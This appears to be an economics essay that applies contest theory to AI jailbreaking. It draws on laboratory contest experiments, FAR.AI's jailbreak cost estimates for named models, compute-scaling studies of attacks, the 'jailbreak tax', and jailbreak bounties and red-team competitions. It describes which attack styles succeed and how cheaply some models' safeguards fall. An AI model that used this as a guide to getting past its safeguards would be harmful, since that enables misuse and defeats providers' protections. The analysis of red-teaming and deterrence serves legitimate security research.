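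Sheremeta argues that wrong beliefs about rivals cannot explain overspending, because anyone who expects rivals to spend more or less than the equilibrium amount does best to spend less. This is correct for two equal players, whose equilibrium lies at the peak of the best-response curve, but not for larger groups or underdogs. In the contest for 120, someone who expects the other three to spend 30 in total, instead of 67.5, does best to spend 30, which is more than the equilibrium amount of 22.5. Likewise, an attacker who underestimates a strong provider's safeguards may spend too much on breaking them even if the attacker's calculations are correct.

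Santos-Pinto and Sekeris (2025), in *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests*, show in theory that slight overconfidence about one's own ability raises effort, while overconfidence that is high relative to the number of players lowers it. In their model, more overconfidence always draws more people into the contest.

### Whether the weaker side gives up

Although participants overspend, most predictions about whether spending will rise or fall hold up in the laboratory. Sheremeta's 2018 review reports that people spend more when the prize is larger and less when luck matters more. It also finds good support for the discouragement effect between unequal rivals in raffles, all-pay contests and tournaments. The effect may be weaker with only two competitors. Dechenaux and colleagues note that players with low stakes behaved more aggressively in a two-player all-pay experiment than in an earlier one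 with six players.

Evidence on whether moving first gives an advantage is mixed, which matters for a provider that hopes to deter attackers with a visible defense. In an experiment by Gill and Prowse, people worked at a real task one after the other, and second movers reduced their effort when they saw that the first mover's was high. Several other experiments found no first-mover advantage. Vogt and colleagues found that second movers often tried to equalize the chances of winning instead of maximizing their own earnings. An attacker who behaved this way would respond to a stronger defense by attacking harder.

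The best-known field evidence comes from golf. In *Quitters Never Win* (2011), the economist Jennifer Brown compared golfers' scores in tournaments with and without Tiger Woods, who dominated the sport in the early 2000s. Scientific American's *Tiger Woods Made Other Golfers Worse* reports that other players needed 0.8 more strokes over four rounds when Woods was competing, and that the top-ranked players' scores worsened most. Brown estimated that the other players' reduced effort earned Woods nearly 6 million dollars in extra prize money between 1999 and 2006, according to *Tiger Woods' superstar status hobbled the competition* (2011). She told Kellogg Insight, a business school's magazine, that there was no significant evidence of intimidation, which could also have explained the worse scores, and that the effect disappeared when Woods was in a slump.

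Connolly and Rendleman disputed Brown's result in 2014. Golfers in the same tournament face the same greens and hole positions, so a hard course raises all their scores together. An analysis that ignores this looks more precise than it is. They also found that the result weakened when they added tournaments that Brown left out.

Babington, Goerg and Kitchens (2017), in *Do Tournaments with Superstars Encourage or Discourage Competition?*, repeated the analysis with both changes. Top-ranked players still scored 1.1 strokes worse over a whole tournament when Woods played, but the margin of error was about two strokes either way. The data are therefore compatible with no effect and with an effect more than twice the 1.4 strokes that Brown had estimated for these players. In the first round alone, the estimate was 0.7 strokes and just missed the usual standard for statistical significance.

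Babington and colleagues studied three other dominant athletes, the golfer Annika Sörenstam and the skiers Hermann Maier and Lindsey Vonn, and found no reliable effect on their closest rivals. Lower-ranked skiers were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to finish a men's downhill race when Maier took part. Babington and colleagues interpret this as a sign that strong competitors may spur others on. But these skiers were no faster, so they may have stopped taking risks to win, which would be a form of discouragement.

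Golf is a weak test of a contest between two sides. The runner-up in a men's tournament gets 10.8% of the prize money, compared with 18% for the winner, so a golfer who cannot beat Woods still has a good reason to try hard. An attacker who fails to get past a provider's safeguards gets nothing, so the laboratory evidence for discouragement is probably more relevant.

### When the attacker needs only one success

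Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta (2018), in *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks*, tested the case closest to jailbreaking, in which the defender must hold every target and the attacker needs to take only one. Pairs of students at Purdue University competed over four targets, half the pairs under the raffle rule and half under the all-pay rule. Holding all four targets was worth 200 tokens to the defender. Taking at least one was worth 40 tokens to the attacker in some rounds and 80 in others, so $k$ was 0.2 or 0.4. The instructions called the targets "boxes" and never mentioned attack or defense.

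The table compares the average results with the equilibrium predictions, some of them calculated here from the paper's formulas.

| Rule and attacker's stake | Attacker's tokens per target: predicted / actual | Defender's tokens per target: predicted / actual | Attacker wins: predicted / actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raffle, 40 | 3.2 / 4.4 | 16.1 / 19.4 | 52% / 51% |
| Raffle, 80 | 5.3 / 7.8 | 13.1 / 19.3 | 74% / 68% |
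| All-pay, 40 | 4.0 / 4.4 | 20.0 / 24.4 | 40% / 33% |
| All-pay, 80 | 6.3 / 7.7 | 15.6 / 15.8 | 69% / 68% |

The theory predicts the attacker's success rate much better than it predicts spending. In the first row, both sides spent at least a fifth more than predicted, and the extra spending largely cancelled out.

Doubling the attacker's stake turned the defender into the underdog. Under the all-pay rule, defenders cut their spending by about a third, as the discouragement effect predicts. Under the raffle rule, they gave up completely in 12% of rounds (theory predicts 17%) but spent more in the others, so their average didn't fall. In the all-pay rounds, the favorite spent over a fifth more than predicted, while the underdog stayed within about 10% of the prediction.

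Under the all-pay rule, the attacker should pick at most one target at random, a strategy the paper calls "guerrilla warfare". Under the raffle rule, the first few tokens on any target bring the largest gain, so the attacker should spread its effort equally over all four. Attackers under the all-pay rule attacked at most one target 81% to 89% of the time. But attackers under the raffle rule also attacked at most one target more than half the time, and attacked all four in only 24% to 32% of rounds. Defenders mostly covered every target under both rules, except when they gave up.

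Kovenock and colleagues suggest that attackers naturally concentrate on one target when one success is enough. Under the raffle rule, doing so somewhat reduced their earnings. Excluding the heaviest overspenders, attackers with a stake of 80 would earn about 23 tokens on average by attacking one target and 29 by attacking all four. The difference disappears when the overspenders are included, because those who attacked all four targets were also more likely to spend far too much.

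Jailbreakers who concentrate on a single weakness may be following a rule of thumb that people also use when luck helps decide the winner, so their concentration is not evidence that the contest is all-pay. A provider should expect such attacks in both kinds of contest.

### Applying the results to jailbreaking

The students in Kovenock and colleagues' experiment earned about $25 each, including $20 for taking part. Their behavior doesn't justify applying a figure such as 72% to a company's spending on safeguards or a criminal group's spending on attacks, because companies and criminal groups have more at stake and more practice. If both sides overspent by the same percentage, the odds in a Tullock contest would also stay the same. If only the attacker overspent by 72%, the break-in chance in the running example would rise from 1% to 1.7%.

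It is unclear whether companies make fewer mistakes than individuals. Sheremeta's 2018 review reports even more overspending in contests between groups than between individuals. However, members of those groups usually decided separately how much to contribute, whereas a provider can set one budget.

Participants in laboratory contests know what the prize is worth, so the experimenter can call any spending above the equilibrium excessive. A real attacker's enjoyment of winning is part of $V_A$, and an outsider cannot tell it apart from a larger financial stake. This enjoyment still raises the amount a defender must spend on deterrence. In the running example, the attacker stands to gain 1 million dollars, and deterring it takes 1 million dollars of defense. If the attacker would also pay 500,000 dollars for the satisfaction of a break-in, deterrence takes 1.5 million dollars. Jailbreakers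 choose to attack, whereas experimenters assign students to that role, so people who love winning or overrate their skill are probably more common among jailbreakers.

The largest difference from jailbreaking is that players in these two-player experiments cannot copy a winning move. The closest laboratory parallel is a contest between groups in which only the best individual effort in each group counts and every member shares the prize. Sheremeta finds that the strongest members of such groups contribute a particularly large share of the effort, while weaker members tend to free-ride. If attackers who share their discoveries behave the same way, total attack effort will depend mostly on a few skilled people, even when thousands use what they find.

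## What it costs to break a model's safeguards

In a laboratory contest, the experimenter sets how much each unit of effort achieves, but for a real AI model, someone has to measure it. FAR.AI tried to do this in July 2026 by searching for universal jailbreaks in four leading models and adding up the cost.

### FAR.AI's search

For *AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI's team collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. These combine into more than 100 million possible attacks. The team drew 1,000 at random, and an experienced tester assembled 500 more from techniques that tend to work. The attacks were meant to get models to help with harmful requests in five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks.

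Trying every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the team first tried each attack on eight requests in each area. If it succeeded on at least half of an area's requests, they tried it on 24 new ones. If it succeeded on half of those, they tried it on the area's full set of 72. The team counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the full set in at least one area.

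| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Average cost per jailbreak found by random search (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6% of random attacks. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 2%. The expert mostly did best in areas where random search had also done well, so experience seems to have made the search more efficient without exposing new kinds of weakness.

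Biology was the exception. The search found no universal biology jailbreak even for the two weaker models, although the expert had found ten for the earlier Grok 4.3. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes 58 dollars as enough to extract harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every area, which seems to conflict with this result.

Grading errors may partly explain the lack of biology jailbreaks. When FAR.AI's staff checked 600 answers by hand, they found that the automated graders had missed 24% of successful jailbreaks overall and 33% in biology. At that rate, a biology jailbreak that always worked would score about 67% and fail the 75% test. The misses must have been uneven, since ten attacks on Grok 4.3 did pass, but the lack of biology jailbreaks is still weaker evidence of good safeguards than it looks. This problem probably matters less for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models,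 because the reviewers found no successful jailbreaks among 200 answers from earlier versions.

### What the dollar figures include

The figures of 58 and 278 dollars are FAR.AI's API charges (fees for using a model through its provider's servers) divided by the number of jailbreaks found. The whole random search therefore cost about 3,700 dollars for Grok 4.5 and 5,000 dollars for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

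An attacker needs only one jailbreak but also wants to know that it is reliable. An appendix to the study estimates the cost of this as

$$\text{price per query} × \text{queries per candidate} × \text{candidates tried} × \text{correction for near-duplicates}.$$

The attacker in this estimate tries each candidate jailbreak on 8 requests and drops it unless at least 4 succeed. The attacker tests the remaining candidates on 103 requests in total, enough to distinguish a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time, and stops at the first one that passes. Outside biology, finding a jailbreak this way costs $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5, depending on the area, and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attacker who skips the 8-request screen pays $719 to $954 for Grok 4.5 and roughly $1,900 to $6,200 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

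The two methods rank the models in the same order but rank the areas differently. Cyberattacks are Grok 4.5's weakest area by simple division, at 24 dollars per jailbreak, but the appendix's method makes them the most expensive of the four areas where the search found any jailbreaks.

The correction for near-duplicates is also questionable. It raises the estimated cost when the successful attacks resemble each other, but for an attacker who draws candidates at random, the chance that the next one works depends only on the fraction of the pool that works. Similarity matters more for the provider, because a single repair might block many similar attacks.

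For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the appendix gives a lower bound of 14,200 dollars on the average cost of a search. The bound reflects the fact that if 1,000 random attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, since a rate that high would produce 1,000 straight failures 5% of the time. Even if the average cost were exactly 14,200 dollars, an attacker with 1,000 dollars would succeed about 7% of the time. The bound is identical for every model and area in which the search found nothing, and it hardly changes with the amount of screening. But the appendix's formula implies that it should vary with each model's prices and fall steeply when the attacker screens first. It is therefore safer to read the bound as a rough common threshold than as an estimate for either model.

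All these figures leave out labor. At the 100 dollars an hour assumed for the attacker in the first numerical example, three hours of work would cost more than the API charges for a Gemini jailbreak. The rewards that providers offer for reported breaks are a better guide to the price of skilled work. FAR.AI also assumes that the attacker already has its toolkit, and says that for anyone else the figures allow only a comparison between models. The figures also leave out account bans. On Grok 4.5, random search needed about 16 candidates for each success, which means over 600 harmful requests in the first screening round alone. A provider that watches for misuse might close several of the attacker's accounts during the search.

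Other omissions make the models look more secure than they are. FAR.AI used only fixed attacks, not adaptive ones, in which the attacker studies each refusal and adjusts. Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a discussion with FAR.AI's Adam Gleave, describes this as a deliberate choice not to set the hardest possible test. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports a universal jailbreak that got help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that withstood every attack in FAR.AI's test.

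Tests by Cisco, a networking company that also sells AI security products, suggest that a fixed test can understate how often attacks succeed. On Cisco's proprietary problems, the success rate rose from 3% for single messages to 25% when the attacker could continue the conversation with GPT-5.4, and from 2% to 11% with Claude Opus 4.5. However, the longer attacks succeeded less often than single messages against all three of Amazon's Nova models.

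For newer models, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives success rates but no costs. In November 2026, attempts to get help with biological weapons succeeded 2.9% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in 24 attempts on the first model and 11 on the second. These rates cannot be compared with FAR.AI's prices, because a single harmful answer is much less than a universal jailbreak.

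Some models cost almost nothing to break. *Security Stress Test* (2026), also from FAR.AI, reports that attackers with little skill succeeded 98% to 100% of the time against DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model. A public jailbreak for the previous version still worked without changes.

### How the chance of success rises with the budget

A price alone doesn't show what an attacker with half or five times that budget can expect. Suppose each try is an independent draw with the same chance of success, and a success costs $C$ dollars on average. An attacker with a budget of $B$ then succeeds with probability

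$$1 - e^{-B/C}.$$

In a Tullock contest with $r = 1$ and a fixed level of defense, the probability is

$$\frac{B}{B + C}, \qquad \text{with } C = c_A θe_D.$$

Here $C$ is what it would cost the attacker to match the provider's effective defense.

| Budget | Independent draws | Tullock, $r = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $0.1C$ | 10% | 9% |
| $C$ | 63% | 50% |
| $5C$ | 99% | 83% |
| $20C$ | nearly 100% | 95% |

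The two cases are almost the same for small budgets and differ most for large ones. An attacker with a budget of $5C$ is almost certain to succeed in the first case but fails one time in six in the second.

FAR.AI's results cannot show which curve is right. The team drew its random attacks independently and assumed independent draws when calculating the cost in the appendix, so its method already assumes the first curve. Testing the curves would require giving groups of attackers different budgets and recording how often each group succeeded.

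Independent draws can still produce the Tullock formula. This can happen in the race that Majumdar and Chavan describe, where the provider may find and fix the weakness before the attacker finds it. It can also happen when targets vary in difficulty, because the easy ones fall early and the rest of the money goes into hard ones. If the success rate per dollar is exponentially distributed across targets with mean $1/C$, the overall chance of success is exactly $B/(B+C)$. The first curve therefore suits one attacker searching one unchanging model, while the Tullock curve may better describe an average over many models, requests and attackers.

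Real attackers can also stop as soon as they succeed, whereas the contest models assume they commit their whole budget in advance. With independent draws, past failures don't change the chance that the next attempt succeeds. The attacker should therefore keep trying until something works, at an average cost of $C$, if $V_A$ is greater than $C$, and should never start if $V_A$ is less than $C$. Under the Tullock curve, repeated failure is a sign that the target is hard, and the attacker should give up after spending $V_A - C$.

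The choice of curve matters less for deterrence. Both curves start with the same slope, so under either one the first dollar is worth spending only if $C$ is below $V_A$.

Both curves also start at zero, which is not quite true of real models. When FAR.AI repeated each of 180 technical requests up to ten times without a jailbreak, Grok 4.5 gave a harmful answer to 15 of them. Hirshleifer's difference form allows for successes like these that take almost no effort.

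### Measuring effort in computing power

In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) measured attack effort in computing operations instead of dollars. They ran automated attacks on ten small open models, with up to ten tries per request, and recorded how the success rate rose with the computation used. The attacks used fixed templates, rewriting by a second AI model, or a search that uses the target's parameters.

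How well a defense worked depended heavily on the attack. Between the smallest and largest versions of Qwen2.5, the computation needed for a 50% success rate rose 20-fold for the parameter search but only 2.8-fold for templates. Templates also needed far less computation to begin with, and still succeeded 94% of the time against the largest version. A sensible attacker would use them, so most of the 20-fold gain gives the provider no protection. The single number $θ$ in the contest models therefore has to describe defense against the working attack that needs the least computation.

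Extra safety training for a version of Qwen3 raised the computation needed for a 50% success rate by 16% for templates and 43% for rewriting. But it also made the parameter search more successful, raising its success rate after ten tries from 36% to 67%. The computation needed for the template attack on the safety-trained model also varied about fivefold between areas of harm.

These results allow a rough check on the assumption of independent draws. Each attack stopped at its first success, so a fixed chance per try would make the success rate rise in proportion to the average computation used. The rise was nearly proportional when the rewriting attack targeted the final version of Tulu 3, another small model. The success rate rose by about 0.69 percentage points per trillion operations up to the 50% mark, and by 0.67 over the whole run. Against the safety-trained Qwen3, the same attack's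 success rate rose by 1.1 points per trillion operations up to the 50% mark but only 0.76 over the whole run. Later tries against Qwen3 were less productive, as one would expect if some requests were much harder than others.

One experiment fits neither curve, because both formulas predict that enough money always brings success. Ehghaghi and colleagues developed attacks on a tiny model and then used them on a larger one, as an attacker might do with a model whose parameters are secret. The success rate rose quickly and then leveled off at about 15%. More computation no longer helped, and the attacker would have needed a different method.

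Computation was not a serious obstacle in any of these tests. Even the parameter search took only one to three minutes per request on a single graphics processor. The study is more useful for comparing attacks than for estimating their cost. Its small models also lacked the separate classifiers and monitoring that protect the leading hosted models.

### Whether skilled attackers can keep up

If attackers search at random, making successful attacks ten times rarer makes them ten times as expensive to find. Some AI safety researchers believe that skilled people do much better, and that each tenfold cut in a model's failure rate adds only a fixed amount of time to their search. The claim comes from an informal account of an experiment by Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, in which contractors searched for inputs that would make a model fail. The argument relies on the fact that an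 attacker needs to find only one weakness.

FAR.AI's data support the claim only in part. Random attacks succeeded 3.5 times less often against Gemini 3.1 Pro than against Grok 4.5, while the expert's attacks succeeded only 1.7 times less often. The expert needed an average of 1.3 attacks per success on Grok 4.5 and 2.2 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, a difference of about one attack. If each further 3.5-fold improvement also added about one attack, the expert should have broken Claude Fable 5 within a handful of tries unless its failure rate was extremely low, but all 500 of the expert's attacks failed. Adaptive attackers might do better, but the rise in expert time that Davies reports, from minutes to hours, also suggests that better defenses can add more than a small fixed delay.

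Even if the claim is true, which side has the advantage depends on what a tenfold cut costs the provider. Both sides' costs rise together if each cut costs about as much as the one before, but the provider falls behind quickly if each cut costs ten times as much as the last.

### What a jailbroken answer is worth

A successful jailbreak can still make the model's answers worse, and so less useful to the attacker. Researchers call this loss the "jailbreak tax." *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) found losses of up to 91%, and they were no smaller in more capable models.

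Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) came to a different conclusion in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. They applied 28 jailbreaks to harmless biology questions and, for each one, used the best of ten ways of asking. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while the much more capable Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when reasoning at maximum effort. A jailbroken Opus 4.6 still scored higher on all five tests than Claude Sonnet 4.5 without a jailbreak.

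The two studies conflict less than they seem to. In the earlier one, the losses above 90% came from attacks in which another AI model rewrites the request, and none of the 28 jailbreaks in the later study worked that way. Most of the 28 also failed to get past Anthropic's current classifiers, so their average loss isn't what a successful attacker would experience. The strongest attack in that study evaded the classifiers 92% to 100% of the time and reduced accuracy by less than 5%. Some complicated attacks also got through fairly often, but they reduced the model's ability by about a third.

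Jailbreaks may reduce a model's performance more on longer projects. Jailbroken models lost more accuracy on reasoning-heavy questions than on questions of fact, and in a preliminary test where the model had to carry out a task by itself, the average loss was 40%. Zhu and colleagues tested only Claude models, and they advise against relying on this loss as a safeguard.

In a contest model, worse answers reduce the attacker's stake $V_A$. Suppose the stake falls in proportion to accuracy. In the running example, with $r = 1$, a 33.1% loss of accuracy would reduce the provider's spending in a Tullock contest from 980,000 dollars to about 660,000, and a 7.7% loss would reduce it to 906,000. As the jailbreak tax disappears, the provider has to spend more to stay equally safe.

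Proportionality is a crude assumption, though. An attacker who can already use an unguarded open-weight model benefits from a jailbreak only to the extent that the jailbroken model gives better answers. A large percentage loss in answer quality might erase that advantage for a mediocre model but barely matter for an outstanding one.

### Why the price of a break-in is not what attackers spend

The price $C$ describes how hard a model is to break at its current level of defense. What attackers actually spend also depends on their stake. In the Tullock equilibrium with $r = 1$, the ratio of the two effective efforts equals $k$, so the attacker spends

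$$c_A e_A = kC.$$

In the running example, $C$ is 980,000 dollars, but the attacker spends 9,800. If the attacker's unit cost falls to a thousandth of the provider's, $C$ falls by 99%, to about 8,300 dollars, while the attacker's spending rises to 83,000.

$C$ also does not show how much the provider spends. It depends on the product $θe_D$, so a model may be cheap to break because its provider put little effort into safeguards or because the effort was ineffective. Distinguishing between these explanations requires data on staff and budgets.

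If FAR.AI's prices are taken at face value, someone who values a universal jailbreak at 10,000 dollars would attack a model that costs 58 dollars to break but not one that costs 14,200. But two hundred people who each value it at 100 dollars could split the 14,200 dollars and each pay less than the jailbreak is worth to them, because they can all use the same one. Deterring the attacker in the running example, who has 1 million dollars at stake, would take a price about 70 times FAR.AI's lower bound of 14,200 dollars.

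## What bounties and prize competitions reveal

FAR.AI's prices for a jailbreak cover computing but not skilled labor. Bounties put a price on the labor, because a provider announces what it will pay for a break and outsiders decide whether the work is worth their time. For a bounty hunter, the reward takes the place of the stake $V_A$, and the hunt is worth starting only if

$$pV_A \ge c_A e_A,$$

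where $p$ is the hunter's own chance of collecting. A 2% chance at 25,000 dollars is worth 500 dollars of effort, or five hours at 100 dollars an hour.

### Hunters as each other's rivals

Many bounties pay only the first person to report a break, so hunters compete with each other as well as with the provider. A competition that gives its prize to the best entrant is an all-pay contest, because every hunter does the work but only one is paid. Weak hunters should therefore mostly stay out, and the combined effort of equally able hunters should be worth about as much as the prize. Tullock regarded such spending as waste, but a provider that runs a competition wants hunters to put in this effort.

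*Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Pitsuwan, 2023) models a bounty in which each hunter knows only their own cost of searching and decides whether to search. Everyone who searches has the same chance of finding the flaw, and if several succeed, one of them, chosen at random, gets the reward. In equilibrium, hunters search only if their cost is below some threshold.

Inviting more people to search for a jailbreak can make a discovery less likely. Suppose the reward is 25,000 dollars and any hunter who searches is certain to find the jailbreak, at a cost of about 20,000 dollars. A single invited hunter will always search. If the provider invites two and both search, each can expect only 12,500 dollars, which doesn't cover the cost. In equilibrium, each searches with a probability of 40%, and the chance that anyone finds the jailbreak falls from 100% to 64%. With an unlimited number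 of hunters, it falls to 37%.

The unlimited case follows from a short formula. Let $C$ be the average cost of a success and $M$ the average number of hunters who succeed. Hunters keep joining until

$$\frac{1-e^{-M}}{M} = \frac{C}{V_A}.$$

The left-hand side is the chance that a successful hunter gets the reward when others may also have succeeded. Someone claims the bounty with probability $1-e^{-M}$. This probability is still 37% if each hunter spends 400 dollars for a 2% chance of success, because a success still costs 20,000 dollars on average. About 23 hunters then take part. If the provider doubles the reward to 50,000 dollars, about 112 hunters take part and the chance of a claim rises to 89%.

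Gersbach and colleagues find that even an unlimited crowd can miss the flaw unless some people find searching no burden, for instance because they enjoy it. Jailbreaking has plenty of such people. In the model, a single prize is also better than several smaller ones for finding the flaw, although it isn't always the cheapest choice for the organizer. In a related model, *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (2024) considers planting a bug with its own reward to attract more searchers, and shows that one planted bug is enough. A planted bug would also be a useful check on the hunters, because if nobody finds a flaw that certainly exists, their failure to find others is little evidence that there are none.

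### What providers pay for

Anthropic's *Model safety bug bounty*, announced in 2024, offered money for universal jailbreaks of safeguards that the company had not yet released. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes a similar program that Anthropic started in May 2025 for an updated version of its classifiers. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) set ten questions about biology and chemistry and paid the most for a single prompt that got answers to all ten. In July 2026, OpenAI doubled the reward and made its biology bounty permanent (OpenAI, 2026). The table compares these rewards with others that news reports sometimes group with them.

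| Program | Top reward (dollars) | What earns it | Who can take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | 15,000 | A universal jailbreak in a high-risk area such as biology | Invited hunters |
| OpenAI biology bounty, 2025 | 25,000 | A universal jailbreak of GPT-5 | Accepted applicants |
| OpenAI biology bounty, from July 2026 | 50,000 | A universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 | Accepted applicants who sign a secrecy agreement |
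| Anthropic cyber program, 2026 | None | Cyberattack jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anyone |
| Gray Swan Arena, October 2026 | 300,000 in total | Hijacking AI agents with hidden instructions | The public |
| OpenAI security bounty, from November 2026 | 172,000 | Flaws in OpenAI's software | Independent researchers |

The two largest sums are for ordinary software vulnerabilities, not jailbreaks. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a base reward of up to 30,000 dollars for a critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT, or up to 100,000 for exceptional findings. Bonuses can bring the total to 172,000. OpenAI's separate program for AI safety problems also excluded jailbreaks when it launched in March, except in occasional private campaigns (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic excludes jailbreaks from its public security bounty too and asks people to report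 them by email.

The Gray Swan prizes are for indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions on a web page or in a forum post so that an AI agent reads and obeys them. The victim is usually the agent's own user, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored the prizes.

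TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* quotes OpenAI's original reason for treating jailbreaks differently from security flaws: model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed." That argument is weaker now that providers can train a classifier against a reported technique within weeks and OpenAI itself pays for universal jailbreaks in biology.

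Still, the gap between rewards for software flaws and rewards for jailbreaks has grown. *Security on the path to AGI* announced that OpenAI's top reward for a software flaw had risen from 20,000 dollars to 100,000, and it later reached 172,000 with bonuses. Gersbach and colleagues cite DiPalantino and Vojnovic's 2009 result that when several all-pay contests run at once, the most skilled people enter those with the highest rewards. Finding software flaws and jailbreaking take somewhat different skills, but anyone who is good at both has a reason to look for software flaws instead.

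### What an unclaimed reward proves

Schechter (2002), in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, proposed rewards as a way to measure security. A system's "cost to break" is the lowest expected cost at which anyone could find and exploit a weakness in it, which corresponds to the price $C$ for the most efficient attacker. Dividing the entry condition by $p$ gives

$$\frac{c_A e_A}{p} \le V_A.$$

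The left-hand side is the hunter's average cost per success, so anyone who can break the system for less than the reward should try. In Schechter's account, the developer pays for every new weakness, repairs it, and leaves the offer open until the reports stop. At that point the cost to break should be at least as high as the reward. A *claimed* reward sets an upper bound on the cost to break, because a criminal could have bought the same break for the same price.

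Competition between hunters weakens the lower bound when only one of them gets paid. In the example above, a success costs $20,000 on average and the reward is $25,000, but the reward still goes unclaimed 63% of the time when the number of hunters is unlimited, because each hunter stays out for fear of finishing second. A permanent bounty is more informative, since the reward would go unclaimed through five such independent rounds only 10% of the time.

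A reward that rises over time can overstate the cost of breaking a system, because hunters may wait for a higher offer. Schechter suggested starting low and raising the reward until someone claims it, which avoids overpaying. *Bug Auctions* (Ozment 2004) analyzes this as an auction in which hunters compete to sell to one buyer. A hunter who has found a weakness gains by waiting but risks losing the reward to someone else. If the best hunter can break a system for 10,000 dollars and knows that the next best needs 30,000, that hunter can wait until the offer is close to 30,000. An unclaimed offer of 25,000 dollars would then overstate the cost by a factor of 2.5. OpenAI's software bounty has a partial remedy. When the company raised its rewards in November, it also paid the difference on awards from the previous 30 days. Hunters who expect such top-ups have less reason to wait.

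Ozment also notes that a reward may go unclaimed because it doesn't cover the cost and risk of dealing with the buyer, and that the producer won't learn of a weakness worth more on the black market than the reward. An attacker who stands to make 1 million dollars from a universal jailbreak has no reason to sell it to OpenAI for 50,000. Schechter adds that a system that costs 1,000 dollars to break can safely protect 100 dollars only if the attacker can't use the same break ten times. This caveat applies strongly to jailbreaks.

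The most detailed results come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5. Before the release, Anthropic and Gray Swan ran a private bounty on Fable 5 and a public one on Claude Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards. Both sought jailbreaks that would get the model to help with cyberattacks. The private bounty received 2,000 submissions, and none succeeded. The public one received about 100,000 attempts and produced two jailbreaks. Neither was universal, and each worked on a single, relatively simple task.

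If the 2,000 private submissions were independent tries, the chance of success per try would be below about 0.15% at 95% confidence, by the reasoning behind FAR.AI's lower bound. But they were probably not independent. If they came from 20 basic ideas with 100 variations each, and the variations of an idea succeed or fail together, the test had only 20 independent tries. The upper limit would then be 14% per idea, and at that rate an attacker with ten new ideas would have a good chance of success.

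Hours measure effort better than attempts do. Anthropic estimates that the public bounty took about 1,000 hours, which is 36 seconds per attempt, so most attempts can't have involved much thought. If universal jailbreaks are found at a constant rate per hour of work, finding none in 1,000 hours implies, again at 95% confidence, that finding one takes more than about 330 hours on average. At 100 dollars an hour, a universal jailbreak would cost more than 33,000 dollars in labor, for participants and working conditions like these. At the same wage, the two narrow jailbreaks cost about 50,000 dollars of labor each.

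The conditions were harder than those a real attacker would face. Participants could not automate their attacks through the API or return to an earlier point in a conversation after the safeguards blocked them. Anthropic also says its verification requirements and the short duration limited the number of attempts in the private bounty.

Specialists outside the bounty got further in less time. Within a few hours of getting access to Fable 5's final safeguards, the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, its testers could sometimes get the model through several steps of an attack, but not reliably through a whole one. The two results are compatible because the bounty required a complete task, but they still show that success depends heavily on who is trying. In another test, described in SC Media's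 *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public*, 30 publicly known techniques all failed to get the same model to answer single questions about cyberattacks.

### Whether hunters behave as the theory predicts

Higher rewards seem to attract more work. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow* (2016) cites research finding that ordinary software bounty programs that paid more received more vulnerability reports. That correlation is weak evidence, because a company with many users and many flaws may also pay more. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025) provides a better test by comparing reports to one of Google's programs before and after a large increase in rewards in July 2024. Google received more high-value bugs after the increase, some from experienced hunters who shifted their attention to the better-paid flaws and some from skilled newcomers. Most reports to Google's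 programs lead to no product bug, so the number of valuable bugs is a better measure than the number of reports.

Jailbreak bounties offer no comparable test. OpenAI doubled its biology reward, but did not say in its announcement how many submissions or awards there had been before the change. It may have raised the reward because nobody had claimed the $25,000, or because it wanted more or better hunters for a more capable model.

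In the best-documented case, a few entrants took all the money. In February 2025, Anthropic opened a demonstration of its Constitutional Classifiers to the public for a week, with eight levels of forbidden questions. By the company's count, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Four cleared all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and they shared $55,000. Either large differences in skill or luck could explain why so few people won, and telling the two apart would take data on whether the same people win repeatedly.

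The same challenge fits the theory of entry less well. The prizes came to about 15 dollars per hour of effort. At 100 dollars an hour, the participants' work was worth almost seven times the prizes, an even larger excess than in most laboratory contests. Many participants were probably working for fun, practice or reputation, which cost the provider nothing, and a hobbyist's time may be worth far less than 100 dollars an hour. A claimed bounty can therefore understate the work behind a break.

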